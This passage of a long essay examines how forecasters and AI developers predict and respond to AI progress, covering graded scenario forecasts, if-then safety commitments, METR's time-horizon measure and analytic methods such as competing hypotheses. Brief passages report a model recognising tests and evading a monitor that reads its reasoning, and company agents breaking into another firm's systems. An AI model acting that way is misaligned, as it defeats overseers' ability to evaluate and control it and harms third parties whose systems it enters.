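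The grading also showed errors that a reputation for boldness might have hidden. Vollmer's worst forecasts were about a test of fixing software, and the other two did worst when forecasting results on a test of AI research tasks. All three had overestimated progress on those tests. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring rule and decided how questions resolved.

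A yearly survey shows whose January forecasts were right, but it doesn't record who revised them in February, when METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon made many of them look too low. If people could update their forecasts each month, and the organisers scored the forecast each person had in place on each day, the survey would also measure revision.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project also graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. For each numerical prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If a score took ten months to rise as far as it did in six and a half months of the scenario, the pace was 65%. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

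That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of these 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. Someone who wanted to call the scenario nearly right or badly wrong could find a supporting number in the same spreadsheet. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the weights together with the predictions.

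The team then used the grade to revise its forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the measured pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The team has moved its dates both earlier and later since 2025, which is to its credit whether or not the scenario proves accurate.

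Predictions without numbers were harder to grade. The scenario predicted that coding agents would be beginning to transform programming, and the team judged this fairly accurate, citing the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding tool. A sceptic could accept that revenue was growing fast but still deny that programming was being transformed, because the scenario didn't define transformation.

Even a carefully defined prediction can be hard to score. The scenario included a prediction that AI products would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had led it to and partly on its own, so the team couldn't decide whether the prediction had failed.

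The scenario's most important claims concern whether AI models have absorbed the rules their developers train into them or only appear to follow them. Nobody could grade these claims because researchers have no agreed way to measure this.

### Why good forecasters were slow on AI

Superforecasters earned that title in scored tournaments, but they repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If the tournaments select people who revise their forecasts well, these underestimates need an explanation.

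Part of the answer may be what forecasters do best, which is to start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and adjust a little, as tournament training teaches. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which discussed the problem after talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. By then, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, a rate of about 4% a year. The forecast was close to this historical rate for human mathematicians, though AI had been improving at mathematics far faster than people do. OpenAI's claimed proof still awaits full validation, so the forecast may not count as a miss.

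A base rate's usefulness depends on the comparison chosen. A forecaster who compared AI's performance in mathematics with its recent trend, instead of with the history of famous problems, would also have been using a base rate, but would have given a higher number.

Tournament forecasters also got feedback sooner than people forecasting AI years ahead. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, so a keen volunteer learned dozens of results a year, but she would have to wait until 2030 to learn the result of a question about AI in 2030. The tournament selected people for skill on short political questions, most of which ended with no change, and those people may not be the best at judging a fast-moving technology years ahead.

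Superforecasters may know too little about AI. AI Futures staff ranked high in the 2025 survey, which fits this explanation. But knowing the field hasn't been enough. Subject experts were no more accurate than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel expected even slower growth in time horizons.

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten don't think the forecasting misses of 2022 to 2026 need much explanation. AI results tend to rise together, so the misses may amount to one large error, which good forecasters sometimes make. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' general skill, but a worse reason for leaving their AI forecasts unadjusted, because whatever caused the error may still be there.

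### Handing the job to AI

An AI system can review a thousand forecasts every morning without getting bored, so it is well suited to frequent revision. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

AI systems did less well in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested several of them on 126 questions from the betting site Polymarket that closed around the start of September. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, market prices scored 0.134, the researchers' own system scored 0.147, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with ordinary search tools scored 0.205. When GPT-5.5 was more than 80% confident, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 95% for the market. The test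 covered less than a week of questions and didn't include the specialised commercial systems. Some Polymarket traders may also use AI, so the market prices may not reflect human judgment alone.

The researchers' system revises its forecast after each line of research by writing a summary of its current probability, the evidence and the questions still open. It then discards the raw search results and continues from that summary. This method alone improved an untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193. The system's forecasts generally got better from the first summary to the last.

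Chai and colleagues also trained the system by grading its reasoning without looking at outcomes, which amounts to process accountability. They did this partly because outcomes were poor evidence about reasoning. In 150 attempts by leading AI systems, the systems picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained an error as when it didn't. The training improved the score further, but the researchers didn't compare it with training on outcomes, so the improvement doesn't contradict the Good Judgment Project's result.

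It's less clear that AI models revise their forecasts well when news arrives. Researchers have tested this by giving models new information and comparing their revisions with those of a crowd of human forecasters. If a credible rumour moves the crowd from 55% to 70%, a good model should move by a similar amount. The models' revisions were often inconsistent or too small. However, the crowd is an imperfect standard because average forecasts often lag behind the news. A model that revises less than a slow crowd is probably underreacting badly, and even a model that matches the crowd may be underreacting.

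Conditional forecasts, such as how likely a war is if a government sends weapons, would be more useful to governments. The Forecasting Research Institute found around 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have since improved but are still worse than the best superforecasters.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. War is more likely if an embassy evacuates its staff, but the evacuation doesn't cause the war. The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which they can't do with real events.

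Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasting systems have so far underestimated AI progress, as have the human forecasters they might replace. Its author asked whether a system would do better if told to assume that progress will be fast. The institute's experts said this doesn't work, because the system keeps its frame and just raises its probabilities on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

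## Indicators and thresholds agreed in advance

A 79-year-old man promises his daughters that he'll stop driving if he has one more accident. He then scrapes a parked van and tells them, truthfully, that it was dark and the van was sticking out. But he could have found an excuse for almost any accident, so the promise helps only if he and his daughters agreed beforehand which excuses would count.

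Forecasters and governments can guard against this resistance by agreeing on indicators and thresholds in advance. An indicator is an observable event that should change a forecast if it occurs. An analyst who decides what an event would mean before it happens doesn't yet know whether it will embarrass her, so she has less reason to play it down. A threshold ties a decision to a measurement. For example, a company might promise to restrict an AI model that passes a certain test.

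Rules like these can also be wrong. If a lorry runs into the father while he is waiting at a red light, his daughters should let him keep his keys.

### Watching for an attack

Intelligence analysts have long kept lists of the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking. Cynthia Grabo, who worked in American intelligence from 1942 to 1980, wrote a classified manual on the subject in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise*, the public version, distinguishes an indicator, a step the enemy might take, from an indication, evidence that the enemy is taking it. Analysts compile the list from what any army needs to fight, the enemy's doctrine, and what the enemy did before earlier wars. Typical items are calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward and emptying hospital beds.

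Suppose a list has ten items, each with a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary week and a 60% chance in the week before an attack. This week five have appeared. Each item that appeared has a likelihood ratio of 6, and each missing item has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 4/9. If the items are independent, the ratio for the whole list is 6⁵ × (4/9)⁵, or about 135, which raises a 1% chance of attack to 58%.

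An analyst may find an innocent reason for each of the five indicators, and so give each a ratio of 1, but still count the missing items as reassuring. Her estimate of the chance of war then falls from 1% to about 0.02%, even though the list should have alarmed her.

To prevent this, her office can decide beforehand how many items will oblige it to make a fresh estimate from all the evidence. With the same invented figures, the choice looks like this:

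| Items needed for an alarm | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | about four a year | 1% |
| 5 of 10 | about one in 12 years | 17% |
| 7 of 10 | about one in 2,000 years | 62% |

Real lists produce many more false alarms than this because the items aren't independent. One large exercise can bring out both reservists and ammunition. Analysts can group items that share a cause and give the most weight to items that an exercise wouldn't produce. An army on exercise has little reason to empty its hospitals, and its ally has little reason to fly advisers home, as the Soviets did from Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

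### Finding questions that would change a forecast

Armies have to do certain things before they attack, but it's much less obvious what someone worried about AI should watch for. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried using a method called conditional trees to find out, and it published the results in 2024.

The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events would most change that estimate. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions that would later have a clear yes or no answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

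The researchers used these answers to score each question by its value of information, meaning how far learning the answer should move the final forecast. In the simplest version, you multiply the size of the change in the forecast after a "yes" by the chance of a "yes", do the same for a "no", and add the two.

In 2024 the institute's questions also went to the public, when Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of them to its forecasters. One asks whether AI will take administrative power away from people before 2030. Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of extinction at 13% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Say that a forecaster agrees with both figures, and thinks the event itself has a 12.5% chance. Her forecast today must then be the weighted average of the two:

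0.125 × 13% + 0.875 × 5% = 6%

If she has been telling people 10%, one of her four numbers is wrong. The check also shows that the indicator can move her forecast down as well as up. If the event hasn't happened by 2030, she has to lower her forecast from 6% to 5%.

The table compares this indicator with two others. The conditional forecasts in the first two rows come from Metaculus, and the other figures are invented.

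| Indicator | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes administrative power before 2030 | 12.5% | 13% | 5% | 1.75 points |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 50% | 8% | 4% | 2 points |
| AI beats the champion at a popular game | 50% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.2 points |

The revenue question ranks slightly higher than the far more dramatic question listed above it, because the dramatic event probably won't happen. If the researchers squared each change first, giving large changes more weight, those two would switch places. The game question ranks last either way, though it might well attract the most forecasters.

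A forecaster can use the revenue question before 2030. Doubling every two years means growing about elevenfold in seven years, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025 alone. If that growth raises her probability of a "yes" from 50% to 90%, her forecast of extinction should already have risen from 6% to 7.6%.

The institute compared its questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, the institute's were on average nine times as informative. If the two sets were equally informative, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But the scores came from only eight people, and the popular questions were easy to beat because they hadn't been written to predict extinction.

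It's also unclear whether the superforecasters would change their minds as they said they would. Tetlock's political experts had also stated their probabilities in advance, and they still changed their views too little when events went against them. Writing the numbers down lets others see that failure, which may be most of the benefit.

For some questions, people also need to agree beforehand on which view an outcome would support. Another of the ten questions is whether somebody will shut down an AI system because it tried to gain power. A pessimist could count such a shutdown as proof that AI seeks power, while an optimist could count it as proof that people catch this behavior in time.

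### If-then commitments

AI developers have also promised to act on certain evidence. Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these promises in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If an AI model can do a specified dangerous thing, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. His main example was a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction.

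Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the following year, argued that such commitments let people who disagree about the future cooperate. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can promise to slow down if it appears, because she doesn't expect to have to. That is also a reason to doubt the commitments, since people promise more easily when they don't expect to have to act on it.

Several developers had already written policies of this kind. OpenAI's has two main levels: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. For computer security, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

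According to Reuters, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in a post, *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

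Crossing the threshold changed who could use the model and how, but it only delayed the release. OpenAI was probably cautious partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Still, the company began to act when it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting to be sure.

An outside test suggests the designation was right. The British government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a newer version of Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The tested models lacked the guardrails of the public versions.

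The institute had recorded its prediction, so nobody could claim afterwards that the result was much as expected. Its chief executive said it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre revised both a forecast and the advice based on it when it told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Tests can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can appear to be below a threshold that it has passed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses OpenAI's safety document for the newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

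### A promise withdrawn

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company's main reason was that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company could no longer do useful safety research. It also argued that tests often left it unclear whether a model was dangerous, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments and the rest of the industry.

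The first reason concerns the benefit of pausing, not the likelihood of danger. Suppose Anthropic would lose 1 unit by pausing. The pause would prevent a loss of 20 units if its rivals paused too, but only 2 if they carried on. Pausing then becomes worthwhile at a 5% probability of danger if rivals also pause, and at 50% if they don't.

But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well. Its October 2024 policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones, so it had foreseen part of the problem. It would have been more honest to promise from the start to pause if its rivals did, or if it was far enough ahead to pause without falling behind.

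Withdrawing the promise wasn't necessarily wrong, since keeping a rule that you have come to think harmful is also a failure to revise. But it makes Anthropic's next promise less valuable. Outsiders who relied on this one have learned that the company can rewrite its policy when keeping it would be difficult, which is when a commitment is supposed to matter.

### A line that Anthropic may have crossed

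Anthropic still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

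The company wrote in a risk report in August that, in its view, none of its models had yet crossed this "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR then found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving its official verdict. She wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

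Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on details that the simple wording leaves open. METR's estimate of about 2 covers the speed-up from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), which is below the threshold. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in general. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3, so on its evidence alone, the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold may be near even.

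That should be enough to act on, if the burden of the protections is much smaller than the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model. Anthropic meant to have the protections ready by the time it reached the threshold, so it needed to start on them well before anyone could prove it had reached it. OpenAI's standard for Astra was whether it could rule out the danger, which is a better test for when to start than whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold.

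Another weakness is that Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects the evidence and announces the result. METR reviewed the company's February risk report in May and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

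Anthropic could remove any confidential information from the public version of the autumn investigation, but METR secured in advance the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Without that agreement, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

### When the measure runs out

A threshold also needs a measurement that still works when the danger arrives. METR's time horizon, one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress, stopped working for the best models in 2026.

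For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR ran each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take skilled people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The method works when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others.

Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a new model completes 90% of them, which is odds of 9 to 1. Its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is longer than any task the researchers tested, so they have to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If doubling a task's length divides the odds by three, the time horizon is 64 hours. If doubling the length halves the odds, the time horizon is 144 hours, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show which is right.

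METR had anticipated the problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had moved to a larger set and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with either set. Running both measures side by side is good practice because otherwise people can blame any change in the trend on the new tasks.

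The larger set of problems was hard enough for only weeks. In February Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which made it difficult for METR to put an upper limit on the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was noisy. By mid-August METR had added no model to its tracker since Claude Mythos Preview in May. If a company had promised in 2025 to act when a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have told it whether one had, because METR could measure reliably only up to 16 hours.

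Two later analyses suggest that a threshold in hours would have been unreliable even with longer tasks. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

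In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, examined the human completion times behind METR's time horizons. METR had averaged only the successful attempts, and it used estimates for some tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, the estimated date of crossing any fixed threshold would then be almost five months too early or too late. The measure is therefore much better for judging the speed of progress than for deciding when AI has reached a particular level.

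METR published its replacement on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that a computer can't mark.

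Models' ability kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can mark. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The test designs had improved, though. METR rated the best designs a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use.

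Other organisations have drawn harder tests from their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are still well below 100%, so they could serve as indicators for some time. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publish measurements like these.

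An average like this can change without any change in the models. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave the agents equal amounts of each task, the average would be 52%. With three times as much monitoring as coding, it would be 65.5%. Anyone who ties a threshold to the average should fix the mix of tasks in advance.

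A similar problem arises with human judges, who may become harder to please after seeing better models. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An organisation that relies on human grades could check whether the judges' standard has moved by mixing some of last year's answers, unlabelled, with the new ones.

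## Competing hypotheses, appointed critics and adversarial collaboration

Indicators and thresholds only help with dangers someone has already thought of. The parents who blamed their anaemic daughter's tiredness on her phone would never have listed paleness as a warning sign. They might have done better to write down every explanation they could think of, or to ask a friend to argue that the phone wasn't the cause. If a grandmother suspected illness, they could have agreed with her on what evidence would settle the question. Intelligence agencies and researchers have formal versions of all three.

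### Filling in a matrix

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation they find likeliest, look for evidence that fits it and stop there. He developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to make them compare several explanations at once. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who think differently.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
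3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help you choose between them.
5. Work down each column, looking for evidence against the hypothesis. The one with the least against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
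7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you think are wrong.
8. Name future events that would change your mind.

The small matrix below compares hypotheses about why AI benchmark scores rose faster in 2026. A plus means you would expect the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and a minus means the evidence would be surprising.

| Evidence | AI sped up research | Companies spent more | Developers trained models for the benchmarks |
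|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rose faster | + | + | + |
| Anthropic's staff say AI makes them far more productive | + | + | + |
| METR is confident that extra training compute wasn't the cause | + | − | + |
| Several systems got perfect scores on new olympiad problems | + | + | − |
| Success on OpenAI's real tasks grew more slowly than benchmark trends | − | − | + |

The top two rows don't help to choose between the hypotheses. If scores had a 90% chance of rising faster under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1, and three hypotheses that each started with a probability of one in three stay there. Adding a hundred similar items wouldn't change that. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but learns little about which illness it is.

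An item with a row of pluses can still help distinguish between hypotheses. It may have a 90% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 60% chance under another, and an analyst could reasonably mark both with a plus. Ten independent items like that favour the first hypothesis over the second by about 58 to 1, and an analyst who deleted them at step 4 would lose that information. Heuer suggests that analysts sometimes put probabilities in the cells, which avoids this problem.

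Training for the benchmarks and AI-assisted research tie with one minus each, while spending has two. Heuer calls such a count only a rough ranking, and one of the minuses against spending is weak because it concerns only training compute. The tie depends on the last row, which covers only a few months. Without it, the matrix has no minus against AI-assisted research, so that row is the one to check. For step 8, an analyst could watch new private tests. If developers are training for the benchmarks, their models should improve less on those tests than on public ones.

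The matrix is awkward for this question because all three explanations could be partly true. Rewording each hypothesis as "this caused more than half of the speed-up" removes the overlap, but then the matrix needs a fourth column for the possibility that no single cause did.

Heuer also warns against rejecting a hypothesis just because there is no evidence for it. In 1998 American intelligence agencies had seen no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then it did. Heuer thinks ACH would have made analysts ask whether they could expect to see the preparations if India was hiding them. But analysts following the same advice in 2002 would have kept hidden weapons in Iraq as a hypothesis, when there were none. ACH can help analysts consider a possibility, but they still have to judge how likely it is.

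### Trials of the method

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. According to an earlier report on the experiment by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), the 24 participants had to judge whether a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* happened because a sailor rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device.

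Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end the researchers thought friction had the best support. Participants' main error was to give more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. They rarely mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour.

ACH reduced this bias only in people without experience of intelligence analysis. Among them, the correlation between confidence in a hypothesis and how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the experienced participants, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of these groups had only five to seven people. At the end, both the ACH group and the others still thought ramming was the most likely cause.

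Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A random half received half a day of ACH training before the test, and the rest received it afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke. The correct answer was the Conda, the tribe he had a 46% chance of belonging to.

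Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

ACH did make analysts better at recognising which facts were useful. But only three of those using it took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 who had not yet been trained. ACH has no step for considering such base rates, which were essential here. The correct probabilities imply that the 12 facts fit a tribe called the Acanda about as well as they fit the Conda, but there are six times as many Conda.

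Only five of the analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted the evidence for and against, which was probably wise, since the rule discards useful information. The trial therefore shows the effect of an agency teaching ACH, which may differ from the effect of analysts following it exactly.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH with 227 Canadian graduates. Because supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence doesn't arrive as neat percentages, the study used vaguer evidence, such as claims that something was "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. ACH did not make the graduates' probabilities more consistent. Those who used it also tended to treat a claim that a suspect had a 50% chance of being a gang member as evidence that he was one.

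Another British trial, which used a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence swayed people. But a trial that small would miss a moderate effect more than half the time.

All these trials gave participants the hypotheses, so they didn't test the step most likely to change a frame, which is coming up with hypotheses. An Israeli officer in 1973 might have read the reports differently if "Egypt will fight a limited war without new bombers" had been one of the listed hypotheses. There is little direct evidence on this step. Dhami and colleagues mention research on 27 junior engineers, in which those using ACH didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than those using two other techniques.

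### Averaging and correcting probabilities

The British analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that ACH helped.

A computer can correct such totals by finding the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 50%, 40%, 60% and 30%, the total is 80 points too high, so the computer subtracts 20 from each and gets 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%. This correction cut the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 9.

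Those are large improvements on a very poor start. Somebody who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points. Using each tribe's share of the population as the estimate would have reduced the error to 9.5 points, almost as good as the average of 50 analysts. But the analysts' average did contain some real information, because it ranked the tribes more accurately as it included more analysts, which doesn't happen when you average random numbers.

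Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, asked people playing the part of analysts to give probabilities before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). As Karvetski and Mandel summarise the results, averaged answers were less accurate after ACH than before, and the gap grew as more people's answers were averaged. ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. Averaging can't cancel out a mistake that everybody makes, which may be why ACH did more harm in larger groups.

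Short training in probability looks more promising. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 analysts before and after such training. The share who always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. But he retested them immediately afterward, so the benefit may not have lasted.

Averaging can't supply a possibility that nobody considered, and it can't remove a shared error, such as the 2021 contest's low forecast for MATH.

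### Appointed critics

For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, known as the devil's advocate, to argue against making someone a saint. Companies and armies have copied the idea by asking someone to criticize a plan before they adopt it.

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on the practice. People who received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it generally made better decisions than those who received only the recommendation. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, a related method in which the critic also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Much of this research used invented business problems, in which nobody had a career or a long-held belief to defend.

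In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. Groups came up with more and better solutions after hearing from someone who really disagreed than after hearing from a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the devil's advocate believed her own arguments. In a related experiment, role-played criticism led people to think of more reasons for their original view. But the researchers counted and rated ideas, so they didn't show that sincere dissent makes forecasts more accurate.

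Sincerity might matter partly because a sincere objection can itself be evidence that an assessment is wrong. An officer who has to object to every assessment will do so whether or not it is wrong, so the fact that she objects has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her arguments may be excellent, but a busy general has to read them to find out. Suppose instead that she objects only when she is worried, which happens with 60% of wrong assessments and 10% of correct ones. Her objection then has a likelihood ratio of 6, even before the general reads her arguments.

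After the 1973 war, Israel's Military Intelligence set up a small review unit, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described it in 2007 as an office of experienced officers who criticise the division's work and write papers arguing against it. Those papers go to the head of Military Intelligence and to the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise can't soften them first.

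After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli media reported that the unit's head had sent several warnings in September, questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred and saying that a confrontation might be close. The official assessment didn't change. The press accounts are too brief to show whether the unit expected anything like a mass invasion.

These warnings are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because a unit that has spent fifty years disagreeing will probably have disagreed shortly before any surprise. Its readers also had trouble judging the warnings, since they were used to receiving such papers in quiet months too. If the unit attached a probability to each objection, readers could learn over the years how seriously to take a warning it rated at 40%.

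Sincerity wasn't enough either. V, the non-commissioned officer who warned that Hamas was practising its plan, believed her warning, but her superiors dismissed it.

### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what would count as evidence for each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the idea. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

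They could settle the question because they had data on thousands of people. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a question with no such data, whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks the participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each reading one another's arguments, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

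The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median forecast fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. To reach 20%, a sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200, or roughly five independent warnings that are each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

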